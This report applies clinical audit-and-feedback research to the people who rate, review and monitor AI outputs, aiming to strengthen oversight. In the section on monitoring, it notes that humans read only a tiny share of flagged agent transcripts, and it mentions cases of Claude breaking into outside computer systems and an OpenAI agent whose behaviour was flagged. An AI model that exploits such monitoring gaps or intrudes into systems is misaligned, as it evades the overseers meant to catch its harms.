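# Lessons from clinical audit and feedback for improving human oversight of AI outputs

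## What clinical audit and feedback is, and who oversees AI outputs

Clinical audit and feedback is a way of improving the work of health professionals. Someone measures the practice of a professional or team over a period, compares it with a standard, and reports the result to them. Health services, insurers and professional bodies use the method widely, partly to improve care and partly to hold clinicians to account. Researchers have tested it in hundreds of randomised trials. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review that pools those trials, covers 292 of them in its 2026 edition and reports that the usual effect was a small to moderate improvement.

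A manager could audit the work of people who check AI outputs in much the same way. Contractors score chatbot answers, radiologists correct reports that software has drafted, and researchers at AI companies read records of what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) have done. Few studies have tested audit and feedback on these people directly, so applying the results of clinical trials to them is mostly prediction. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

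### One audit cycle

Antibiotic prescribing is an ordinary example. Some form of prescribing was the target in 138 of the 292 trials, and test ordering was the target in 103. The practice and the numbers that follow are invented.

A group of family doctors wants to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics. They start by choosing a standard. Since viruses cause most cases of acute bronchitis, they decide not to prescribe antibiotics to otherwise healthy adults with bronchitis unless there are signs of pneumonia. The standard has to be specific enough that two people reading the same patient record would agree on whether the doctor followed it.

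Next, an analyst measures performance by taking three months of records and counting, for each doctor, the visits that fall under the rule and how many of those ended without a prescription. One doctor saw 40 such patients and prescribed for 22, so she followed the standard in 18 visits, or 45%. This is her baseline performance. The analyst compares it with a comparator, here the 80% that the best doctors in the group achieve, and a senior colleague discusses the result with her. Together they write an action plan. When a patient asks for antibiotics, she will explain how long a cough normally lasts and offer a second appointment if it goes on longer.

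Three months later the analyst counts again. Suppose the doctor now follows the standard in 26 of 40 visits, a rise from 45% to 65%. The feedback may have caused the rise, but so could a milder winter or a different mix of patients. Researchers therefore assign some doctors at random to receive feedback and others to go without.

The trials vary a good deal around this pattern. Some doctors received feedback once and others every month. It came on paper, on a screen or in conversation, from a supervisor, a colleague or the researchers. Feedback was often combined with other interventions, and in 56% of the study arms that Cochrane examined, clinicians also received some form of education. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of the trials, so there is less evidence about nurses and pharmacists, and less still about people outside health care.

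### Why a visible gap might change practice

Audit and feedback rests on the theory that people who see their performance fall short of a standard they accept will try to close the gap. Ivers, Sales and colleagues (2014), in *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*, describe recognising poor performance as a cue for action, and they prefer audit to self-assessment because it can supply objective data about the gap. They draw on several older theories from psychology. Control theory describes behaviour as a continual comparison between a present state and a goal. Feedback intervention theory adds that feedback helps more when it directs attention to the task than when it directs attention elsewhere. For instance, a report from a regulator may leave the recipient distressed and thinking about the threat rather than about prescribing.

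The theory assumes that the recipient believes the data are valid, recent and about her own work, and that she trusts whoever delivers them. She also has to know what the target is and care about reaching it. The behaviour has to be within her control and ability, and she needs some idea of what to do differently. If one of these conditions fails, she can relieve the discomfort without changing her behaviour, by deciding that the data are wrong or the target is foolish. The doctor at 45% might say, perhaps correctly, that her patients are older and sicker than her colleagues'.

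Ivers and colleagues present most of these conditions as the tentative consensus of experts who met for two days in 2012. One observational study they cite fits the list poorly, because clinicians changed more after feedback on recommendations they rated as incompatible with their values, which they had followed less to begin with, than on recommendations they found compatible. Agreement with the standard may therefore matter less than the room left for improvement. The trials do little to settle this, since most of their designers did not build explicitly on any theory, and comparing feedback with no feedback cannot show which condition made feedback effective.

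### Raters, reviewers and monitors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a user who happens to notice a mistake does not count as overseeing the system. An organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them the means to act. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

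The same researchers distinguish three ways oversight can work, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the AI system fails (handover), find its errors and decide whether to override it (error detection), or rely on it selectively enough that person and system together do better than either alone (synergy). Audit and feedback is most directly relevant to error detection, because an overseer (any person who rates, reviews or monitors AI outputs) makes many separate judgments, and a manager can count how many were right.

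Raters score or rank AI outputs, often to produce the data on which companies train and evaluate models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the human feedback platforms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model as well as rate a fixed set of answers. The feedback raters receive, if any, is normally about how often their scores match those of other raters or answers that the company prepared in advance. They seldom learn how their scores affected the model.

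A reviewer checks an AI output before anyone uses it, and may correct or reject it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. She gets feedback mostly by chance. A later scan or an operation may contradict the report she approved, perhaps months later, but an error that harms nobody may never be discovered. An organisation can do better by auditing diagnoses systematically. In a second example from the same researchers, software that looks for bleeding in the brain helps clinicians read head scans, a separate program records the diagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits them. This is most of an audit cycle, but it improves the clinicians' reading only if someone reports the results to them.

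Monitors watch AI activity for rare, serious problems. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. It is a November 2026 report from Apollo Research, which studies and tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A monitor who investigates a flag usually finds out whether it was a false alarm, but she doesn't hear about the problems that she or the software missed. No one else seems to hear about them either. The Apollo researchers know of no public test of the people who read the flags, although they and others have tested the software that raises them. Anthropic has written that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI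 lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The Apollo researchers suggest filling this gap with seeded errors, which are known faults that someone places in the work stream on purpose.

### How much AI activity people review

AI monitors are software that watches other AI systems, and people now see only a tiny share of the activity being monitored. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read 0.0001% or less. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

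These figures come from two Anthropic publications, the September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the company's August 2026 risk report. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news story about the post, reports 100,000 flags a week, with about 50 of the highest-priority cases going to people. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), discussing the risk report, also gives about 50 a week. It adds that the reviewers are AI control researchers (specialists in containing AI systems that may be working against their developers) and that software removes false positives before the cases reach them. The Apollo researchers therefore copied the figures correctly, but these sources don't independently confirm them because they all rely on Anthropic.

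The same researchers infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the work of the company's internal coding agents went to people for review. This share is higher than Anthropic's, but the two companies count different things, and neither claims to monitor every use of its agents.

Software does the rest of the checking. A separate system at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. When the company later searched its archives for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and that Claude reviewed those as well.

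A human monitor can therefore catch only what the software passes on. If the software passes on 80% of the serious cases and the person recognises 60% of those, together they catch 48%, and feedback to the person cannot raise that above 80%. Reviewers' capacity is also limited. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, people would need nearly two years to read them, though a company in an emergency could presumably speed up.

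### Catch rates, false alarms and a running example

An overseer can err by passing a faulty output or by flagging a sound one. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that she flags, which doctors call sensitivity and psychologists call the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she flags. Both rates are needed to judge an overseer, because one who flags every output has a catch rate of 100%.

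Companies publish both detection rates and false alarm rates for software. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 judge the safety of each conversation just after responding in it. It flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Conversations counted as potentially harmful if a stronger piece of software had flagged them, so the 78% measures how often the model agreed with another fallible judge.

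Prevalence is the share of outputs that are faulty, and it varies greatly between jobs. A reviewer of draft reports may encounter several faults a week, whereas Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents. Rare faults are harder for people to catch than common ones, even when they are equally subtle.

An invented example, used from here on, puts the terms together. A company employs 40 reviewers, each of whom checks 500 AI outputs a month. Of those outputs 2% are faulty. The reviewers catch 60% of the faults and wrongly flag 4% of the sound outputs. One reviewer's month then looks like this:

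| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | about 20 | about 470 | 490 |

Across the team, 160 faulty outputs get through every month, even though each reviewer is right about 95% of the time. A single accuracy score is close to useless in work like this, because a reviewer who flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time.

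The catch rate and the false alarm rate also tend to rise and fall together, and signal detection theory, from psychology, explains why. It assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how likely it is to be faulty. Faulty outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from faulty and sound outputs overlap. Discrimination is the ability to tell the two kinds of output apart, measured by the distance between their average impressions, written d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the overseer flags an output. Two reviewers can have the same discrimination but different criteria, and the one with the lower criterion will tend to flag more outputs of both kinds.

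If the impressions from each group follow bell curves of equal width, both quantities can be worked out from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 60% becomes 0.25. For the reviewers in the example, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0. A d′ of zero would mean they were guessing. Their criterion is 0.75, and the positive sign means they lean towards passing outputs.

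If the company asks each reviewer to catch eight faults a month instead of six, she can do it by flagging on weaker evidence, without getting any better at the job. With d′ still at 2.0, a catch rate of 80% brings a false alarm rate of about 12%, so she raises some 60 false alarms a month instead of 20. To catch eight faults with only 20 false alarms, she would have to raise her d′ to about 2.6. A report that showed only catch rates would look the same in both cases, although only the second is an improvement in skill.

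### Where overseeing differs from prescribing

The doctor in the bronchitis example already knows how to withhold a prescription, so once she accepts that she prescribes too often, she can start to change at the next appointment. Much of the feedback tested in clinical trials concerns choices like this, between actions the clinician can already perform. A reviewer of AI outputs who misses four faults in ten mostly either didn't see them or judged them harmless. Telling her that she catches 60% of faults may give her a reason to try harder, but it doesn't show her what she missed. Her easiest response is to change her threshold for flagging a fault.

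Consistent with this, Ivers and colleagues tentatively found that audit and feedback was less effective when the targeted change was more complex, such as one that required special skills. This suggests that feedback would help overseers less than prescribers, at least when overseers miss errors because they lack skill. Feedback could help more when they miss errors through haste or inattention, because it prompts more effort. Some clinical work, such as reading mammograms, is also detection, and results from that work should apply to AI oversight more reliably than results from prescribing.

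Reviewing AI outputs also changes faster than clinical work. Next winter's bronchitis will look much like this winter's, so a second audit tests the doctor on the same task as the first. Between two audits of a person who reviews AI outputs, the company may have replaced the model with one that makes fewer or different mistakes. The share of mistakes the reviewer catches could fall even if her skill stayed the same.

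The hardest difference from clinical audit is that the right answer about an AI output is often unknown. For bronchitis, a guideline supplies the standard and the patient's record shows whether the doctor followed it. The reviewers' catch rate of 60% is known only because the example is invented. A real company could check the flags its reviewers raised, but it would not see the four faults that each reviewer let through unless somebody else came across them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic says the fourth surfaced only after staff gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, noticed a set that the search had missed. The problem is worse with raters, because there may be no correct answer as to which of two answers is more helpful or fairer. A manager can still compare a rater with her colleagues or with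 an expert, but this measures agreement, and a rater who differs from the rest may be the one who is right.

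## How much improvement to expect

A typical audit and feedback programme improves practice by a few percentage points. The best evidence comes from Cochrane's review of 292 trials that randomly assigned professionals or groups of professionals, gave audit and feedback to at least one group, and measured practice objectively. Of these trials, 177 compared audit and feedback with a control group on a total of 558 outcomes that a clinician either achieves or doesn't, such as ordering a recommended test.

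### Median, mean and spread

The median gain over the control group was 2.7 percentage points. The interquartile range was 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. The reviewers' meta-analysis of the trials found a mean gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

The mean is more than twice the median, probably because a minority of programmes did very well. If nine programmes raised performance by 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 28 points, for example, the median would be 3 and the mean 6.2, with half of the total gain coming from one programme. Cochrane's results are skewed in the same direction, since the top of the interquartile range is 5.9 points above the median and the bottom is 2.7 points below it. The meta-analysis also gives larger trials more weight, which would raise the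 mean if those trials had larger effects.

A manager planning one programme should start from the median improvement, 2.7 points. The mean, 6.2 points, is more useful to an organisation that runs many programmes, because a few large successes would make up for the failures. *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice*, a review of how people design such programmes, quotes the median and calls it modest. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, quote the mean.

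Cochrane rates the certainty of the pooled estimates as moderate, which means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially. It judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias. Few of the programmes consisted of feedback alone. Many clinicians also received education, 15% of study arms included reminders, and the average arm used about five techniques for changing behaviour. In the newer review, a larger number of added interventions was associated with larger effects, although in 2014 Ivers and colleagues thought that adding them might offer little benefit over feedback alone. A company that only emails its reviewers their scores should probably expect less improvement than the pooled estimates.

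The review first appeared in March 2025, and its record now carries a 2026 issue number. The trials, the estimates and the date of the main search (June 2020) are the same in both versions. The versions differ on the date of a later search, from which the reviewers listed new trials without analysing them. The 2025 Cochrane record gives February 2024, and the current one gives February 2022. In either case, the pooled figures include nothing published after June 2020.

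### Estimates since 2003

The median has fallen with each edition of the review:

| Edition | Search up to | Median gain (points) | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | January 2001 | 7 | 2 to 11 |
| 2006 | January 2004 | 5 | 3 to 11 |
| 2012 | December 2010 | 4.3 | 0.5 to 16 |
| 2025 and 2026 | June 2020 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 |

This doesn't show that feedback has become less effective, because the reviewers also changed their methods. In 2012 they counted only each trial's main outcomes and required feedback to be a core part of the programme. In the current edition they count every practice that the feedback targeted and include trials in which feedback was one component among several. Secondary outcomes may well improve less than the ones a programme was built around, which would pull the median down. Ivers, who led the Cochrane review, and Foy report that effects have grown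 slightly over the past decade, perhaps because people now design feedback better.

In *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) looked for a trend by using one consistent method to recalculate the median improvement as each trial was published. They used 98 comparisons from 62 trials in the 2012 edition. The median was 5.7 points in 2002, after 51 comparisons, 3.5 points in 2006, after 86, and 4.4 points after all 98. They judged the estimate stable since 2003, which is a little generous given that it then moved by two points. Still, a trial's publication year did not help to explain its result.

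They concluded that more trials of feedback against usual care would teach researchers little and might no longer be an ethical use of money and effort. They recommended comparing different kinds of feedback instead. There was plenty of room to improve on the designs already tested. In 47% of the existing trials, clinicians received feedback only once, and in 61% the feedback contained neither an explicit goal nor an action plan. They made an exception for settings, professions and behaviours that earlier trials had seldom covered, where a few simple comparisons could show whether the usual result holds. Overseeing AI outputs falls under this exception, so a trial of feedback against no feedback would still be worth running.

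### Antibiotic prescribing

More recent evidence exists for one clinical behaviour. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, searched for trials up to May 2024 and pooled 56 of them. In the trials that measured each outcome, feedback reduced:

- the total volume of antibiotics by 11% (21 trials)
- unnecessary antibiotic courses by 23% (16 trials)
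- overlong courses by 13% (4 trials)
- the choice of broad-spectrum drugs, which kill many kinds of bacteria, by 17% (17 trials)

These are relative reductions, so their size in percentage points depends on how often doctors prescribed before. The doctor in the bronchitis example prescribed unnecessarily in 55% of visits. A 23% reduction would bring that to about 42%, a gain of 13 points in correct practice. For a colleague who prescribed unnecessarily in 10% of visits, the same reduction would be a gain of 2.3 points.

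Results also varied widely between trials. For total volume, an estimated 97% of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance (I² = 97%). Researchers defined outcomes differently across trials and did not consistently check whether clinicians received the feedback as planned. Even so, these results are more favourable than Cochrane's median would suggest. Feedback may work unusually well for reducing antibiotic prescriptions for viral infections, because the error is common and doctors can stop making it immediately.

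### Converting odds ratios into catch rates

Cochrane also expresses its result as an odds ratio of 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 1.64. The odds of correct practice are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the odds with feedback divided by the odds without. To apply it to overseers, one has to assume that catching a fault responds to feedback as correct clinical practice does. The conversion then takes three steps:

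1. Turn the catch rate into odds. A catch rate of 60% is 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 1.5 × 1.47 = 2.205.
3. Turn the result back into a proportion: 2.205 ÷ (1 + 2.205) = 68.8%.

The same odds ratio produces very different gains from different starting points. The last column supposes that a team receives 400 faulty outputs a month:

| Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Gain (points) | Faults missed, before and after |
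|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.9% | 7.9 | 300 → 268 |
| 50% | 59.5% | 9.5 | 200 → 162 |
| 60% | 68.8% | 8.8 | 160 → 125 |
| 75% | 81.5% | 6.5 | 100 → 74 |
| 90% | 93.0% | 3.0 | 40 → 28 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 | 20 → 14 |

At a catch rate of 95%, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points removes nearly a third of the misses. Where a missed fault does serious harm, that could matter more than a larger percentage-point gain on a less important task.

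The 40 reviewers in the running example receive 400 faulty outputs a month and miss 160 of them. They would catch 11 more with Cochrane's median gain of 2.7 percentage points, 25 more with the mean gain of 6.2 points, and 35 more with the odds ratio of 1.47. The last estimate is higher because the reviewers now catch 60% of faulty outputs, and a given odds ratio adds more points when the baseline is nearer the middle of the range. An odds ratio of 1.47 equals 6.2 points only when the baseline is about 76% or about 17%. The company would do best to plan for 11 more and regard 35 as a good result.

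None of these figures shows how much a single programme's effect might differ from the average. Cochrane's confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect and need not contain the results of most new programmes. A prediction interval gives the likely range for the next programme. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a review of ways to reduce tests and treatments of little value, reports a pooled odds ratio for low-value care of 0.82, where a figure below 1 is an improvement, with a prediction interval from 0.48 to 1.40. A new programme might therefore roughly halve the odds of low-value care or increase them by 40%.

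Expressed in terms of correct practice, that interval runs from 0.71 to 2.08. For the reviewers, it would mean catching between 52% and 76% of faults, or between 33 fewer faults each month and 63 more. The estimate comes from only six trials, and the certainty of the evidence was low, so the exact limits are not very reliable. But the interval is consistent with Cochrane's finding that about a quarter of results showed no gain.

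### Larger gains where baseline performance is low

The Cochrane review and its earlier editions found larger effects where baseline performance was lower. In trials up to 2010, the expected gain was about 9 points where clinicians followed the standard 25% of the time, 7 points where they followed it 50% of the time, and 5 points where they followed it 75% of the time. One explanation is that clinicians have a stronger reason to act when their results are far below the standard. Ivers and colleagues mention this in their paper on the theory of feedback, but add that low performers may simply have more room to improve.

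A ceiling effect is a limit on how much a high score can rise. A doctor who already follows the standard in 98% of cases can improve by at most two percentage points. Ivers and Foy describe two trials that show how much this matters. In West Yorkshire, England, general practices that received feedback, educational visits and computerised support reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2% of cases, a gain of two points. In rural China, a programme for hospital doctors cut antibiotic prescribing for children with upper respiratory infections from 82% to 40%, while prescribing in the control group fell from 75% to 70%. The researchers estimated the gain at 29 points after adjusting for the different starting levels.

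The Chinese programme's improvement was almost 15 times as large in percentage points, but the odds ratios were closer, at about 3.5 and 1.4. The ceiling therefore explains much of the difference, but not all. The Chinese programme also trained the doctors, educated parents and asked the heaviest prescribers to explain themselves at monthly meetings, and any of these could explain the rest.

Limited room for improvement may also explain a disappointing result from Switzerland. *Effectiveness and safety of electronically delivered prescribing feedback and decision support*, which reports a British trial, contrasts two earlier trials. Feedback to 2,900 Swiss physicians, who already prescribed few antibiotics, made no overall difference to their antibiotic prescribing, whereas feedback to practices chosen for their high prescribing reduced it. But the Swiss physicians received feedback quarterly,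 while the British trial sent it monthly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of baseline prescribing.

The ceiling explanation can be checked. If feedback had the same odds ratio at every baseline, gains in percentage points would be largest in the middle of the scale and smaller at both ends. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion about medical treatments, which in its model benefit patients at moderate risk the most. With an odds ratio of 1.47, clinicians starting at 25% would gain 7.9 points and those starting at 50% would gain 9.5. The trials up to 2010 appear to show the reverse, with gains of about 9 points at 25% and 7 at 50%, so a low baseline may increase the gain by more than the extra room for improvement would explain.

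That evidence is weak, because the researchers fitted a straight line to the trials. If most trials had baselines above 50%, where gains shrink towards the ceiling, the line would slope down and predict the largest gains at the lowest baselines, whatever the actual gains there. A larger odds ratio in trials with low baselines would be stronger evidence. *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives a reason for caution, because in its worked example, adding baseline risk to a model that already used odds did not improve the fit.

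Regression to the mean is the other rival explanation. An unusually bad result is partly bad luck, so the next result tends to be better. *Moving the mean with feedback* (Linder, 2016) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about an Israeli flight instructor who believed in harsh criticism because trainees almost always flew better after it. Kahneman asked the officers to throw coins twice at a target behind their backs. Those who missed badly the first time generally did better on the second throw, and those who had come close generally did worse, although nobody had criticised or praised them.

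Suppose all 40 reviewers in the running example are equally good, and each sees ten faults a month with a 60% chance of catching each one. By luck alone, about seven will catch four or fewer in a given month. They will average 3.6 that month and about six the next. A manager who gave feedback only to those seven would see their catch rate rise from 36% to about 60% even if none of them had read it.

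*Using Feedback to Promote Physical Activity* reports a similar pattern. After an email about their activity, the least active participants became more active and the most active became less so. The apparent advantage of negative over positive feedback disappeared once the researchers accounted for how active people had been beforehand.

A control group protects a trial's average result from this problem, because luck evens out in both groups. In *Decreasing Inappropriate Use of Antibiotics in Primary Care*, a trial from four South American countries, family doctors who received online feedback on clinical cases reduced their antibiotic prescribing for acute bronchitis from 71.6% to 56%. Prescribing in the control group also fell, from 61.2% to 52.1%, which leaves a difference of 6.5 points. Without a control group, the effect would have looked like 15.6 points. Even 6.5 points may be too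 large, since the feedback group started ten points higher and so had further to fall back towards the average.

Regression to the mean therefore can't explain why feedback works on average in randomised trials, but it could still exaggerate the link between low baselines and large effects. When the people who receive feedback start unusually badly by chance, their baseline looks low and their later improvement looks large. Across many trials, the two will be correlated even if the true effect is the same everywhere. Imperfect measurement of the baseline causes a similar problem. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* explains that meta-analysts usually estimate baseline risk from the control group's results. If that group does badly by chance, the trial will again seem to combine a low baseline with a large effect.

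The most defensible conclusion is that feedback needs room for improvement to work, and that nobody has shown low performers to respond more for any other reason. But room for improvement isn't enough by itself. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services*, a study without randomisation, found no significant improvement on the measures where institutions had the most to gain, such as written plans for follow-up. It suggests that people may consider their score good enough, may not see the measure as important, or may lack the support they need to improve. Ivers and Foy also expect little from feedback where performance is already high, but think that very poor performance may call for something more intensive.

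The finding compares whole trials, and Ivers and colleagues warn in their cumulative analysis that a relationship between trials may not hold within them. A team with a catch rate of 60% is a better candidate for feedback than a team at 95%, but these averages don't show whether, within a team, a reviewer at 40% will improve more than a colleague at 70%.

### Applying the estimates to AI oversight

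Ivers and Foy write that audit and feedback depends on someone being able to measure the relevant parts of the work accurately and quickly, and on professionals trying to close the gaps they learn about. The clinical estimates apply to overseers only if both conditions hold for them and effort can close the gap. The West Yorkshire programme improved prescribing, which doctors control, but had no effect on more complex targets such as diabetes control, which also depends on patients. The pooled figures therefore probably overstate how much feedback would help reviewers who miss faults because they lack skill rather than because they rush.

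Unlike most gains in the clinical trials, a higher catch rate may also bring more false alarms. If the reviewers gain 6.2 points only by flagging on weaker evidence, their false alarm rate rises from 4% to about 5.6%. The team would catch 25 more faults a month and raise about 320 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a false alarm takes to clear and how much harm a missed fault does.

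Reviewing fits the clinical evidence best of the three oversight jobs, at least where a second person can check the output against a source or a rule. A reviewer handles hundreds of similar outputs a month and can start checking more carefully the next day. At a catch rate of 60%, she also has plenty of room to improve.

The clinical evidence applies less well to rating. A rater makes enough judgments for a manager to detect a change quickly, and an odds ratio of 1.47 might be a fair guess at how much her agreement with reference answers would improve. But where the reference answers are matters of opinion, she may only have learned to give the answers the company expects. The assumption about motivation is also weaker if she is paid by the task, because taking more care would reduce her pay.

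The clinical estimates apply least well to monitoring. Suppose two serious problems a year reach a monitor. Her measured catch rate for the year can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so she can learn almost nothing from it about her skill or how much she needs to improve. Even if feedback raised her true catch rate by 6.2 points, she would catch one more serious problem about every eight years.

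## Measuring each overseer's performance

To tell a reviewer that she catches 60% of faults, a company has to know which of the outputs she saw were faulty. Clinicians call the source of that knowledge a reference standard. A company can get one in four ways: an expert can re-review a sample of the work, staff can wait for later outcomes, a manager can compare overseers with one another, or someone can plant errors and see who finds them. The same person may get a different score from each method.

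### Expert re-review and later outcomes

Expert re-review is the method closest to an ordinary clinical audit. A senior colleague takes a random sample of finished work, including outputs that the reviewer passed, and judges it again. This takes a lot of expert time when faults are rare. In the running example, each reviewer passes about 474 outputs a month, of which four are faulty, so an expert has to reread about 120 to find one miss. Rereading a tenth of the team's work would occupy four people full time and uncover at most 16 of the month's 160 misses. Sampling the outputs that look risky would find more, but the company would then have to weight the results by each output's chance of selection, or the catch rate would describe only the risky outputs.

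Experts also make mistakes, and when faults are rare, even a few mistakes distort the reviewer's score. Suppose an expert rereads all 500 of a reviewer's outputs without knowing her decisions, catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound outputs. The expert will label about 13 outputs faulty, including five that are sound. The reviewer will have flagged about five of the 13, so her catch rate will look like 39% instead of 60%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both overlook the same subtle faults, or if the expert can see the reviewer's decisions and tends to agree with them, the reviewer's score may be too high instead. Having a second expert settle each disagreement would reduce the problem but cost more.

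*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference standard can affect measured performance. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and comments. One researcher, who had also read the AI comments, set the reference scores. The AI assistance reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale when measured against those scores, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first-round consensus.

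Later outcomes don't depend on an expert's opinion in the same way. In breast screening, a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and a clear result two years later confirms that a woman was healthy. Two years is too long to wait when a company replaces its AI model every few months. Outcome data are also incomplete. Nobody finds out what harm a blocked output would have done, and the faulty outputs that reviewers are later found to have missed will mostly be those that did serious harm.

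### Agreement between raters

Comparing overseers with one another, as companies often do with raters, requires only that several people judge the same outputs, but the majority is sometimes wrong. One video that Dong and colleagues used, about meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If a thirteenth expert had also caught the mistake, comparison with the other 12 would have counted that correct judgment as an error.

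Suppose raters choose between two answers and the majority is right 80% of the time. A rater who is always right will agree with the majority on 80% of items. A rater who always predicts the majority's answer and gives it will agree on 100% of items but be right on only 80%. If a company pays or retains raters according to agreement, it will favour the second rater.

Overseers can also agree for the wrong reasons. In the teaching study, the experts' agreement rose from 0.38 when they worked alone to 0.50 after they had seen the AI judge's scores and comments, on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may reflect better judgment, but people who have all read the same advice will agree more even if the advice is bad.

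A manager can measure part of a rater's work even when her judgments have no correct answer. Giving her the same pair of answers twice, a few weeks apart and in reversed order, shows how consistent she is without assuming which answer is better. The manager can also plant pairs in which one answer is clearly better, for instance because the other contains an arithmetic error. A low score on those would show carelessness or a gap in knowledge. If a rater often disagrees with her colleagues on contested items, the manager should ask for her reasons before counting the disagreement against her.

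### How airports plant false threats

With seeded errors the right answer is known in advance, because someone put the error there. Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection, which works as follows:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. At one European airport each of two libraries held about 1,000 images, at least 600 of them of bombs, and showed every item from four angles. Staff replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.
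2. As a screener works, software picks a threat and a position at random and projects the threat into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Airports do this with 1% to 4% of bags.
3. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message shows at once whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag's image again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
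4. If she doesn't respond within a set time, a message tells her that she has missed a projected threat.
5. The system records each hit and miss, and the airport typically adds up each screener's results every six months.

Screeners know that the system measures them, but they don't know which bags contain a projection. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Screeners also see threats more often because of projection, which may help them stay alert.

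The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airports to send complete results to the national database, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports were not doing so. The gaps limited TSA's ability to use the results in training, and TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

### Whether the scores measure skill

The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences rather than luck, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually estimate it by splitting each person's results in two and correlating the halves. The usual advice is to require a reliability of at least 0.7 to treat a score as a first indication, and at least 0.8 before the score has consequences for an individual.

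In an early study, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that scores were unreliable for 333 people who screened cabin bags. Even with seven months of data, the correlation between screeners' results on odd and even days was only 0.33, and no way of splitting the data gave more than 0.58. The projected threats were so easy that almost everyone scored near the top. Among 74 people who screened checked luggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Their threats were harder, and they saw complete images of bags prepared in advance, so a given bomb was always in the same place in the same bag and its difficulty didn't vary from one screener to the next.

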